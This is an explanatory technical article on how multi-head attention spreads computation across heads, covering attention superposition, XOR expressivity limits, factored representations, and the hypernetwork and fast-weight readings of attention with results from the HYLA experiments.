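Because the heads' outputs are summed, the model predicts the completion only if 0 occurred. Adding more skip-trigrams that start with 0 takes more room in the OV circuits but no additional heads. Trained models don't separate the two roles this neatly, and each head handles a subset of the skip-trigrams. A full transformer might not even need the first head, because the current token's embedding also reaches the logits directly through the residual stream and could raise the same completions.

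After this analysis, Anthropic was no longer sure that "superposition" was the best description. One can see the task as having just two features, "predict the usual completion of the current token" and "cancel that prediction unless 0 occurred". The model has a head for each, and the skip-trigrams are higher-level features built from these two. On this view, the features don't have to share heads, and the heads only seemed overloaded because the researchers were counting skip-trigrams instead of the simpler features the model uses. This objection is convincing for this task, and it also fits the tiny indirect-object model with two heads in one layer, where one head wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other their difference.

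### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

In an OV-coherent task, the token attended from is always the same, but the right output depends on several earlier tokens together. A head therefore needs to copy different information from one token depending on tokens it is not attending to. One such toy task uses tokens 1 to 4 as signals and 5 to 11 as noise, and the model must answer at a final token, 0. Each text contains two signal tokens, which may be identical, and each of the ten possible pairs has its own answer.

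One-layer models with two heads learned this task perfectly, usually with the same strategy. Each head has an order of preference and gives nearly all its attention to the first signal token in that order that is present. One head might have the order 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2. When a head attends to a token low in its order, the tokens before it in the order must be absent from the text. If the first head attends to 3, for example, there can't be a 2, so its OV circuit can leave out the answer for the pair 2–3.

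| Signal tokens | First head attends to | Answers it raises | Second head attends to | Answers it raises | Raised by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 1–3, 3–3, 3–4 | 4 | 2–4, 3–4, 4–4 | 3–4 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1–2, 2–2, 2–3, 2–4 | 1 | 1–1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 | 1–2 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1–4, 4–4 | 4 | 2–4, 3–4, 4–4 | 4–4 |

The same procedure gives the right answer for the other seven pairs. The reversed orders also ensure that the heads attend to different signal tokens whenever the two tokens differ. Neither head can see the other's pattern, but training produced two orders that work together.

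But the task doesn't require two heads. A single head can solve it if its internal vectors have at least four dimensions. It attends equally to both signal tokens, and each token adds 2 to every answer that pairs it with a different token and 3 to the answer for its own repetition. For 3 and 4, the answer 3–4 receives 2 + 2 = 4, while 3–3 and 4–4 receive 3 each and all others at most 2. For 4 and 4, the answer 4–4 receives 6, and no other receives more than 4. (The head averages the two contributions, which halves all the totals and doesn't change their order.)

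Two-head models used the reversed orders even when they had enough dimensions for the simpler one-head method. They spread one computation over two heads without needing the extra capacity, which is different from fitting in more features than there is room for. The case that interference is necessary is stronger when each head's internal vector is a single number, because the one-head method then no longer works, while two heads can still solve the task perfectly.

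### Five features in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) contains a clearer case of superposition. It used generated data with five attentional features, each with its own attention pattern $A_k$ and OV circuit $W_k$, both with mostly zero entries. The target output was the sum of what the five features would write, with negative entries set to zero, and the model had to reproduce it with only two heads. The model learned mixing coefficients $m_{hk}$ that combined the five patterns into two, and it used the same coefficients to combine the five OV circuits.

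Multiplying this out shows the cost of the compression. With $m_k$ for the two coefficients of feature $k$, and with $A_k W_l$ standing for the operation of attending with pattern $A_k$ and copying through $W_l$, the two heads together compute

$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_k m_{hk} A_k\Big)\Big(\sum_l m_{hl} W_l\Big) = \sum_k \lVert m_k\rVert^2 A_k W_k \;+\; \sum_{k\neq l} (m_k\cdot m_l)\, A_k W_l$$

If every $m_k$ has length 1, the first sum is the target. The second sum is interference, in which the heads attend according to one feature and copy according to another. It would disappear if the five vectors were all at right angles to each other, but only two can be in two dimensions. When patterns and OV circuits are sparse, most interference terms have little effect on any given input, so accepting them can be worthwhile.

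Anthropic found that the learned coefficients formed a geometric arrangement strongly reminiscent of that in its earlier models of superposition in neurons. With dense OV circuits, signs of superposition mostly disappeared. The model receives the five attention patterns as input, while a real layer would have to learn to produce them. The setup also doesn't test whether query and key matrices, followed by a softmax, could produce the two mixed patterns.

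### What one head cannot compute

The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, build on a result by Viswanathan that no single attention head followed by a linear classifier can compute it. Suppose a head gives the tokens 0 and 1 the positive weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ before normalisation, and their values are $v_0$ and $v_1$. Its outputs for the possible inputs are

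$$y_{00} = v_0, \qquad y_{11} = v_1, \qquad y_{01} = y_{10} = \frac{\alpha_0 v_0 + \alpha_1 v_1}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1}$$

The output for inputs 01 and 10 lies on the line segment between the outputs for 00 and 11. A linear classifier splits the space with a flat boundary. If the outputs for 00 and 11 are on the same side of that boundary, every point between them is too, so the classifier cannot separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11, even with wider vectors or more precise numbers.

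Nor does information about position. If the head treats the first and second bits differently, let $Z_{00}$, $Z_{01}$ and so on be the total weights before normalisation. The four inputs use the same two bits in the same two positions, only combined differently, so

$$Z_{00}\,y_{00} + Z_{11}\,y_{11} = Z_{01}\,y_{01} + Z_{10}\,y_{10}, \qquad Z_{00}+Z_{11} = Z_{01}+Z_{10}$$

Dividing the first equation by the shared total weight gives a point on both the segment from $y_{00}$ to $y_{11}$ and the segment from $y_{01}$ to $y_{10}$. Because the segments share this point, no flat boundary can separate them.

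Two heads can do it. The first gives each 1 nine times the attention weight it gives each 0, and writes the share of its attention that falls on 1s. The second gives each 0 nine times the weight it gives each 1, and writes the negative of the share of its own attention that falls on 1s.

| Input | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
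| 11 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.4 on the sum gives the right answer. The first head approximates OR (at least one bit is 1), the second approximates AND (both are 1) with a minus sign, and OR minus AND is XOR. The model only adds the heads' outputs, but the softmax normalisation makes each output a nonlinear function of the input, so the sum can support a computation that neither head supports alone.

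Hsu and Xu extended the result to $n$ bits. If $H$ heads feed into a readout that takes the sign of a polynomial of degree $D$, computing the XOR of $n$ bits requires

$$D \times H \ge n$$

To see why, we can write each head's output as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are linear in the bits (up to a constant). Putting $H$ such fractions over a common denominator gives a numerator of degree $H$, and a readout of degree $D$ raises this to at most $D \times H$. The denominators are positive, so clearing them doesn't change the sign. By a known theorem, a polynomial whose sign matches the XOR of $n$ bits on every input must have degree at least $n$. The XOR of eight bits therefore needs at least eight heads with a linear readout and at least four with a quadratic one. Hsu and Xu also constructed layers that reach this limit.

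Their other result concerns finding both the smallest and the largest of $n$ numbers between 1 and $M$, with a separate linear classifier for each. A single head can easily find one or the other. If its attention weights increase with the size of the number, the smallest number in the list receives little weight, so its value vector has to stand out from those of the larger numbers. If the weights decrease, the same is true of the largest. By a theorem in combinatorics, any assignment of weights contains a long increasing or decreasing run, so one of the two tasks always requires many value vectors to stand out in this way. For one head to do both tasks when $M$ is at least about $n^2$, the number of dimensions, the bits of precision or the logarithm of the vectors' length must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Two heads can do both with only about $8 \ln M$ dimensions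 each and whole-number entries.

These limits depend on how simple the readout is. In a transformer, a feed-forward layer normally follows the heads, and a single head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function if its vectors are wide or precise enough. The position where the model must answer also matters. Hsu and Xu cite a task from Tesfaye and colleagues in which the input contains two items, an index, and a final marker, and the model must output the item the index selects. At the final marker, one head with a linear classifier cannot do this but two heads can. One head is enough if the model may answer at the index instead. The theorems prove that some computations need several heads under specific restrictions, but not that a trained transformer uses several heads whenever it computes something like XOR.

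### What the sum leaves open

In the example with $a + b = 1$, the error determined the total but not how it was split between $a$ and $b$. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether the same is true of trained transformers. It uses the factored sequence process, in which several independent hidden processes (the factors) jointly produce each token. To predict the next token, the model has to update an estimate of each factor's hidden state. Because the researchers know the process that generates the data, they can derive the correct updates exactly.

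A model needs far fewer numbers if it keeps the factors apart. For five factors with three states each, a joint probability distribution takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ numbers, while five separate distributions take only 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides evidence that models use the compact form. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. Early in training, this fell below even the number of dimensions the factored form requires. The models represented the factors in subspaces orthogonal (at right angles) to each other, and they tended to use this form even when the residual stream had as many as 480 dimensions, more than the joint form needs.

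One might expect each factor to have its own heads as well. The ICML study found that this need not happen. The updates for each factor constrain only the total contribution of all heads to that factor's subspace, which leaves considerable freedom in how the heads divide the work. A small example shows why. Suppose two earlier positions should contribute 0.7 and 0.3 to factor F, and 0.2 and 0.8 to factor G. Two heads can achieve this in different ways:

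| | Separate heads | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention to the two positions | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Head 1: strength of writing to F and G | 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Head 2: attention to the two positions | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 |
| Head 2: strength of writing to F and G | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.8 |
| Total contribution to F | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Total contribution to G | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |

In the second column, neither attention pattern matches what F or G requires, although the totals are exactly right.

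In the study, heads can specialise in individual factors, several heads can jointly implement the update for one factor, or a single polysemantic head can contribute to several factors. Which of these regimes occurs depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the matrices that describe how the hidden states change, and it governs how the influence of an earlier token changes with distance.

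For example, an eigenvalue of −0.5 makes that influence alternate in sign as it fades: 1, −0.5, 0.25, … One head can't reproduce this, because its attention weights are never negative and what it copies doesn't depend on distance. Two heads can, if one attends to tokens at even distances and adds what it copies, while the other attends to tokens at odd distances and subtracts it. The architecture shapes the computation in other ways too. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied mainly one-layer transformers trained on sequences from hidden-state processes. It found evidence that these models carry out a partial form of Bayesian updating that handles earlier tokens in parallel, whereas exact updating handles them one by one.

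To recover what the heads do collectively, the ICML study introduces effective subspace attention. This measure combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits send into a given subspace, and yields a single number for the contribution. In the simplified example above, it would amount to

$$E_F(i,j) = \sum_h g_F^h\, A_{ij}^h$$

where $g_F^h$ is the strength with which head $h$ writes to factor F. Both columns of the table give the same $E_F$ and $E_G$, even though the individual patterns differ. An unreadable pattern in one head is therefore compatible with a precise computation by the layer as a whole.

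The measure is most useful when researchers already know which subspaces matter, as they do for factored processes. In language models they usually don't, so a confusing head could be part of a distributed computation or serve several purposes, or the researchers could have chosen the wrong units. Some evidence suggests that language models spread attention computations over heads. Anthropic reported significant evidence of attention superposition, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that most components of one model's query and key matrices have weight in every head.

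## What does it mean to read multi-head attention as a hypernetwork?

Like effective subspace attention, the hypernetwork reading groups the heads of a layer by pairs of positions, but it keeps their whole OV matrices instead of one number per subspace. Each pair of positions then has its own matrix, which depends on how strongly each head attends from one position to the other. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) proposed this reading for the standard attention layer, without changing the model.

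### Networks that output weights

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) introduced the term in *HyperNetworks* and traced the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, in which one network produces context-dependent weight changes for a second network.

In an ordinary network, training sets the weights directly. Here, training adjusts the hypernetwork's own weights $\phi$, and the hypernetwork $g$ turns an input $z$ into weights $W$ for the second network $f$:

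$$W = g(z;\phi), \qquad y = f(x;W)$$

Schug and colleagues call $z$ the latent code and $f$ the value network. One set of weights $\phi$ defines a family of value networks, one for each code. Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) say in *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* that the code can identify a task, come from the input data or be random noise. Training compares only the final output $y$ with the right answer, so the hypernetwork never receives examples of good weights to imitate, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) points out.

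In one experiment, Ha and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. A hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated the 12,544 weights in the digit network's second layer from a code of four numbers. The digit network classified 99.24% of test images correctly, compared with 99.28% for a network trained in the usual way.

The code in that experiment stayed fixed after training. Ha and colleagues also built hypernetworks for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and these compute a new code at every step. In the simplest version, the entries of the code determine how much of each learned matrix $M_k$ goes into the weights:

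$$W(z) = \sum_k z_k M_k$$

This formula needs one full-size matrix for each entry in the code, which took too much memory for large problems. Ha and colleagues switched to a version that uses less memory because it only rescales the rows of a single matrix. The formula with several matrices also appears in attention.

### Swapping the two sums

The derivation starts from the output of an attention layer at position $i$, written as a sum over heads:

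$$\text{out}_i = \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j$$

This is a finite sum with one term for each combination of a head and a source position, and the order of addition doesn't matter. We can therefore sum over heads first:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j\le i} \sum_h A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j$$

All heads read the same vector $x_j$ at position $j$. It is a common factor of the inner sum, and we can take it out:

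$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j\le i} \Big(\sum_h A_{ij}^h\, W_{OV}^h\Big)\, x_j = \sum_{j\le i} W_{ij}\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_{ij}$ is a weighted sum of the heads' OV matrices, which correspond to the $M_k$ in Ha and colleagues' formula. The latent code for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is the list of attention weights $(A_{ij}^1, A_{ij}^2, \dots)$, with one number per head. The hypernetwork turns this list into $W_{ij}$, and the value network multiplies $x_j$ by $W_{ij}$. The value network therefore includes the output matrices as well as the value matrices.

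The query and key matrices, together with the softmax, compute the code, as the small recurrent network did in Ha and colleagues' system. In both cases the code comes from the input data, and training adjusts the part that computes the code along with the matrices that the code mixes.

Every pair of positions in a layer uses the same OV matrices, and only the code differs between pairs. Schug and colleagues suggest that this encourages a model to reuse learned operations and recombine them for new problems. But the identity holds for any weights, even those of an untrained model, so it can't show by itself that trained models do this.

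A model doesn't build the matrices $W_{ij}$ when it runs. A text of 1,000 tokens would need 500,500 of them, one for each pair of a position and a position it can attend to. In a model with a residual stream of 512 dimensions, each matrix would have 262,144 entries. Computing head by head gives the same output with far less computation.

### The same output, grouped both ways

Suppose a layer has two heads and the stream has two dimensions. Head 1 keeps the first coordinate of whatever it attends to, and head 2 keeps the second:

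$$W_{OV}^1 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^2 = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

There are two source positions, with $x_1 = (1, 2)$ and $x_2 = (3, 1)$. Head 1 gives them attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and head 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9. This produces four contributions, one for each head and position:

| | From position 1 | From position 2 | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|
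| Head 1 | (0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| Head 2 | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1.1) |
| Total for the position | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.9) | **(1.4, 1.1)** |

To group by head, we add along each row. Head 1 writes $0.8\cdot1 + 0.2\cdot3 = 1.4$ in the first coordinate and head 2 writes $0.1\cdot2 + 0.9\cdot1 = 1.1$ in the second, so the layer's output is (1.4, 1.1).

Grouping by position means adding down the columns. The code for position 1 is (0.8, 0.1), the weights that the two heads give to that position. For position 2 it is (0.2, 0.9). The two codes produce two different matrices:

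$$W_{i1}\,x_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0.8&0\\0&0.1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1\\2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.8\\0.2\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{i2}\,x_2 = \begin{bmatrix}0.2&0\\0&0.9\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3\\1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.6\\0.9\end{bmatrix}$$

These again add up to (1.4, 1.1). In the first grouping, each head has a fixed operation, and its attention weights determine where that operation applies. The second grouping gives each position its own operation, which keeps mostly the first coordinate at position 1 and mostly the second at position 2.

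### What the reading covers

The identity describes one layer at a time. The vector $x_j$ is the layer's input from the stream at position $j$, so it already includes the outputs of earlier heads, and the identity doesn't separate them. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head changes the later layer's code by changing its keys, but the identity treats that code as given. If we apply the identity to two layers in a row, information that passes from position $k$ through $j$ to $i$ is multiplied by two generated matrices. Expanding their product gives the virtual heads described earlier.

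The hypernetwork is linear, so doubling every entry of the code doubles the matrix. The value network is also linear because it is a single matrix multiplication. In the 2017 transformer, the code's eight numbers determine all 262,144 entries of $W_{ij}$, so the layer can produce only a small family of the possible matrices. The layer as a whole is still nonlinear because of how it computes the code. In a variant called hypernetwork linear attention (HYLA), Schug and colleagues made the value network nonlinear.

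The softmax normalises over positions and not over heads. Each head's weights sum to 1 across positions, but the entries of one code can sum to anything between 0 and the number of heads. They sum to 0.9 for position 1 in the example and to 1.1 for position 2. Because the entries are never negative, the layer can't subtract one head's OV matrix from another's. The matrices for one query must also add up to the same total, whatever the input:

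$$\sum_{j\le i} W_{ij} = \sum_h \Big(\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^h\Big) W_{OV}^h = \sum_h W_{OV}^h$$

In the example, the two matrices add up to the sum of the two OV matrices, which is the identity matrix. If one position gets more of a head's operation, the others must get less.

For the same reason, a code depends on more than the two positions it belongs to. Suppose we add a third position to the example, and it gets a weight of 0.5 in head 1 and 0 in head 2. Head 1's other weights shrink to 0.4 and 0.1, and the code for position 1 changes from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1), although neither the query nor $x_1$ has changed. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights, so each code depends only on its own query and key, and its entries can be negative. Talking-heads attention mixes the heads after the softmax, which amounts to multiplying the code by another learned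 matrix before it sets the weights.

With a single head, the code is one number and $W_{ij} = A_{ij} W_{OV}$. The layer can only vary how strongly it applies its one operation at each position. Schug and colleagues say the mechanism degenerates in this case. The same happens with several heads if they all have the same attention pattern, since they then act as one head whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs.

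When two heads have different attention patterns, what the layer copies from a token can depend on which token attends to it. In the earlier example, where two heads handle three mappings, the code for attending to A is (1, 0) from B, (0, 1) from C and (1, 1) from D. On the hypernetwork reading, the layer combines its two stored operations into a third, which it applies at D.

This reading also requires choosing a scale. Schug and colleagues generate one value network for each pair of positions and sum the results. They point out that one could instead treat everything a query does, including the sum over positions, as one larger network, or treat the whole operation on the sequence as one network. Several other accounts describe attention in terms of generated weights, but with the computation grouped differently or the weights generated at a different time.

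### Linear attention as fast weights

In Schmidhuber's early systems, a "slow" network with fixed weights continually reprogrammed the "fast" weights of another network. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention does the same. For a single head without the softmax, and leaving out the scaling of scores and the output matrix,

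$$\sum_{j\le i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q_i = F_i\, q_i$$

Each $v_j k_j^{\top}$ is a matrix made from one token's value and key. Their sum $F_i$ is the fast weight matrix, and each new token adds a term to it. For example, if the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value 7, the fast weights are (5, 7). A query of (1, 0) retrieves 5, and a query of (0.5, 0.5) retrieves 6. If a third token has the key (1, 0) and the value 2, the weights become (7, 7), and the query (1, 0) now retrieves 7, the sum of the first and third values. Schlag and colleagues use this kind of interference to show that, with keys of length $d$, the matrix can store at most $d$ values without mixing them up.

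The fast weights are a sum over positions and act on the query, whereas Schug and colleagues' generated weights are a sum over heads and act on the source token. With a single head, the fast-weight derivation still works, but the hypernetwork reading leaves only rescaling. The fast-weight derivation doesn't work for standard attention, because the query can't be factored out of the softmax's $e^{q_i\cdot k_j}$. Linear transformers replace this exponential with a product that does factor. According to Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, this also lets the model store a fast-weight matrix, which stays the same size however long the text is, instead of all the earlier keys and values that a standard transformer stores.

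The two readings are easy to confuse because their terms overlap. Schlag and colleagues list "hypernetworks" among the later names for fast weight programmers. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) point out in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* that the fast network could have any architecture, so the original idea was broader than linear attention. Both readings are correct for a linear-attention layer with several heads, because each head has its own fast weights and each pair of positions has its own mixture of OV matrices.

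### A hypernetwork that generates head adapters

Diep, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Hypernetwork-Driven Low-Rank Adaptation Across Attention Heads*, use a hypernetwork in the ordinary sense, as an extra network with weights of its own. Their method, HyRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adapt a trained model to a new task. LoRA leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

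$$W' = W + BA$$

The usual method has no mechanism for coordinating the corrections it learns for different heads. In HyRA, each head $h$ has a learned vector $e^h$. A hypernetwork shared by all heads of the layer uses this vector to generate the matrices $B^h$ for the head's queries and values, so what it learns from one head's errors can affect the corrections for the other heads. On a set of common-sense reasoning tasks, a language model with seven billion parameters averaged 76.6% accuracy with HyRA and 74.1% with LoRA. The gap was larger with only 1% of the training data.

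HyRA's codes identify heads, whereas the codes in Schug and colleagues' reading identify what a layer does between two positions. HyRA's codes also don't depend on the text. After training, the corrections are fixed and Diep and colleagues discard the hypernetwork, so the adapted heads run like any others when the model is used. The results are evidence that sharing information between heads helps during fine-tuning, but they don't bear on whether attention itself works as a hypernetwork.

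### Each head as a two-layer network

Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, read a single head as a feed-forward network with two layers whose weights come from the text. If $X$ is the matrix with the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_i$ as its columns, the output of a head is

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \underbrace{(W_{OV} X)}_{\text{second layer}}\; \text{softmax}\Big(\underbrace{(X^{\top} W_{QK}^{\top})}_{\text{first layer}}\, x_i / \sqrt{d_h}\Big)$$

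The first layer compares the current token with every position it can attend to, which gives one score per position. These scores are the hidden layer, and softmax replaces the usual activation function. The second layer adds up what the head copies from each position. Each new token adds a unit to the hidden layer. Lu and Yang distinguish this from fast weights, where the text sets the weights of a single linear map.

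For head 1 in the two-position example, the hidden layer after the softmax is (0.8, 0.2). The second layer gives the same result as before:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.8\\0.2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1.4\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

The hidden layer consists of one head's attention weights for all positions, while a latent code consists of all heads' attention weights for one position, such as (0.8, 0.1) for position 1. Lu and Yang's network also takes a different input, processing the current token $x_i$, whereas Schug and colleagues' value network processes the source token $x_j$.

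Lu and Yang's reading applies in full to a layer with one head. With several heads, the layer is a sum of parallel two-layer networks, which is the ordinary grouping by head. In a standard head, each hidden unit belongs to one position, and the head doesn't learn to mix these units. Lu and Yang used their reading to design a layer, HyperMLP, that does learn to mix them and replaces the softmax with a simpler function that sets negative scores to zero. They report that HyperMLP consistently outperformed strong softmax-attention models with the same number of parameters.

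## What do the hypernetwork experiments show?

Multi-head attention is equivalent to a hypernetwork for any weights, so only experiments can show whether trained models use this structure. Schug and colleagues suggested that models recombine learned operations by producing new latent codes, which would help explain compositional generalisation, the ability to solve new combinations of familiar parts. To test this, they looked for signs of it in the latent codes of trained models, built a layer with a more powerful hypernetwork, and trained models with a single head, where the hypernetwork has nothing to combine.

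### Two tasks with unseen combinations

One task uses fuzzy logic, which extends logical operations from true and false to all numbers between 0 and 1. "And" ($\wedge$) takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" ($\vee$) takes the larger, and "not" (a bar) subtracts a number from 1. Each function joins several terms with "or", and each term joins all the inputs with "and", some of them negated. For example:

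$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = (x_1\wedge x_2\wedge x_3\wedge x_4)\;\vee\;(\bar x_1\wedge x_2\wedge \bar x_3\wedge x_4)$$

For the inputs 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the left term is 0.2. The right term is the smallest of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so the function returns 0.7.

Four inputs allow 16 terms and 120 pairs of them. Schug and colleagues trained small two-layer models on some combinations and tested them on the others, but every term in a test function had also appeared in training as part of another function. Each prompt contains several worked examples of one function, followed by a set of inputs without the result. The model has to infer the function from the examples and supply the missing number.

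With enough examples in the prompt, the models could solve unseen combinations of familiar terms, though they did worse as the researchers withheld more combinations from training. All of them failed on functions made of terms that never occurred in training, so they had learned to recombine particular terms rather than to apply fuzzy logic in general.

The other task is a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people see a grid of three by three figures and have to work out the missing last one. In the symbolic version, each panel of the grid consists of four numbers from 0 to 7, and a rule governs how each number changes along a row. There are eight rules:

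- The number stays constant.
- It goes up by 1, up by 2, down by 1 or down by 2 at each step (four rules).
- The last number is the sum of the other two.
- The last number is the difference between the other two.
- The same three numbers appear in every row, in varying order.

Arithmetic wraps around at 8. If the rows for one of the four numbers are (3, 7, 2), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 5, ?), the rule is addition and the answer is 3.

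The task also shuffles the four numbers within each panel, in a different order for each column but the same order in every row. A model must work out which numbers belong together before it can identify their rules. There are 330 possible combinations of four rules, with repeats allowed, and the researchers held out 25% of them. An answer counts as correct only if all four numbers are right, so random guesses would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts.

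Schug and colleagues trained models with 4 to 16 layers on 10 to 40 million problems. With enough data and a large enough model, models with ordinary softmax attention solved 80% of the problems with unseen combinations of rules. The question is whether these standard transformers recombine rules through their latent codes.

### Reading the rules from the latent code

The researchers recorded how much attention the final token gives to itself in each head, so the code for a layer with 16 heads is 16 numbers. They plotted these codes in two dimensions, with similar codes close together. In the final layer, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the rule the model had to apply. In early layers, the clusters had more to do with the size of the numbers involved.

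They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify the rule from the code. It learned from problems with familiar combinations of rules and could identify the rules in unseen combinations, especially from the codes of later layers. The same method recovered the terms of unseen fuzzy-logic functions.

The classifier works even on combinations it wasn't trained on, so each rule affects the code in a recognisable way whichever other rules accompany it. If a model had an unrelated code for every combination, the classifier would fail on new ones. In models with the modified layer described below, addition and subtraction also had very similar codes. Schug and colleagues suggest that the model may use one operation for both and flip the sign of an input.

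But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. The result also doesn't favour the hypernetwork reading over the ordinary grouping by head. The constant rule requires looking at only one earlier panel in the row, while addition requires both. If heads attend to different panels for different rules, a classifier can identify the rule from their attention weights, even if we describe the layer as a sum of separate heads.

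With softmax attention, this affects even the weight the final token gives to itself. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to an earlier panel has at most 0.1 left for the final token, while one that gives 0.2 to earlier panels has 0.8 left. The classifier could identify the rule from these remainders, although they mainly reflect how much attention the head gives to other tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because the codes also formed clusters in models without a softmax.

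Schug and colleagues changed the architecture, but they report no experiment that swaps one rule's code for another's and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Such an experiment would give more direct evidence than decoding the code does.

### A layer with a more powerful hypernetwork

In a conference talk, Schug and colleagues called their modified layer, HYLA, an "experimental intervention". If attention benefits from working as a hypernetwork, they reasoned, a more powerful hypernetwork should improve compositional generalisation. HYLA changes three things in linear attention, whose weights are the raw scores $s_{ij}^h$:

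$$a_{ij}^h = \frac{s_{ij}^h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_g (s_{ij}^g)^2}}, \qquad \text{HYLA}(x)_i = \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h a_{ij}^h W_O^h\Big)\;\phi\Big(\sum_h a_{ij}^h W_V^h\, x_j\Big)$$

The formula on the left normalises each latent code across the $H$ heads, a step the researchers call RMSHead, whereas softmax attention normalises across positions. In the formula on the right, the layer uses the code to mix the heads' value matrices and then their output matrices, applying the nonlinearity $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$ to each entry in between. This makes the value network a two-layer network, with the weights of both layers depending on the code. These changes add no parameters.

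Suppose, for example, that head 1 reads the first coordinate of the source token and writes to the first coordinate of the output, head 2 does the same for the second coordinate, and the code is (1, −1). For the source token (3, 1), linear attention writes (3, −1), while HYLA computes $\phi(3-1)=2$ and then writes (2, −2). For the source token (1, 3), linear attention writes (1, −3), while HYLA computes $\phi(1-3)=0$ and writes nothing. HYLA writes only when the first coordinate is larger than the second, a comparison that a linear value network cannot make.

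Using the code twice changes the layer even without the nonlinearity. Multiplying out the two mixtures gives

$$\Big(\sum_h a^h W_O^h\Big)\Big(\sum_g a^g W_V^g\Big) = \sum_h (a^h)^2\, W_O^h W_V^h + \sum_{h\neq g} a^h a^g\, W_O^h W_V^g$$

In the last sum, one head's output matrix writes what another head's value matrix has read, so HYLA lets heads in the same layer interact directly. Ordinary attention has no such terms, which makes HYLA a different function. If HYLA performs better, this could be because it makes fuller use of a mechanism ordinary attention already has, or because it can compute things ordinary attention can't.

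### Which of the changes help?

Schug and colleagues ran a series of comparisons to separate the effects of the changes. The table gives their results on unseen combinations, with standard errors over three training runs. For the fuzzy-logic task, they used sequences of 32 tokens and held out 70% of the functions. Scores on this task are $R^2$, the percentage of variation in the correct answers that the model's predictions account for. The Raven models had four layers and trained on 20 million problems.

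| Layer | Symbolic Raven, accuracy (%) | Fuzzy logic, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 56.56 ± 1.05 | 63.28 ± 2.31 |
| Linear attention | 56.30 ± 1.11 | 59.89 ± 5.22 |
| HYLA | 69.13 ± 1.90 | 81.13 ± 7.77 |
| Linear attention with RMSHead | 59.01 ± 2.50 | 68.93 ± 5.10 |
| Linear attention with RMSHead and nonlinear values | 55.38 ± 0.32 | 56.91 ± 4.25 |
| HYLA without RMSHead | 62.53 ± 5.73 | 81.27 ± 7.88 |
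| HYLA without nonlinearity | 56.54 ± 0.21 | 84.54 ± 5.32 |
| HYLA without either | 56.33 ± 1.41 | 79.42 ± 7.43 |
| HYLA with softmax instead of RMSHead | 38.21 ± 2.98 | 70.98 ± 7.08 |
| HYLA with a deeper value network | 66.59 ± 0.08 | 87.65 ± 4.54 |
| Softmax attention with mixture of experts | 57.68 ± 1.31 | 63.83 ± 6.07 |
| Linear attention with mixture of experts | 64.34 ± 4.30 | 60.09 ± 6.16 |
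| HYLA with mixture of experts | 66.94 ± 3.94 | 82.37 ± 6.55 |

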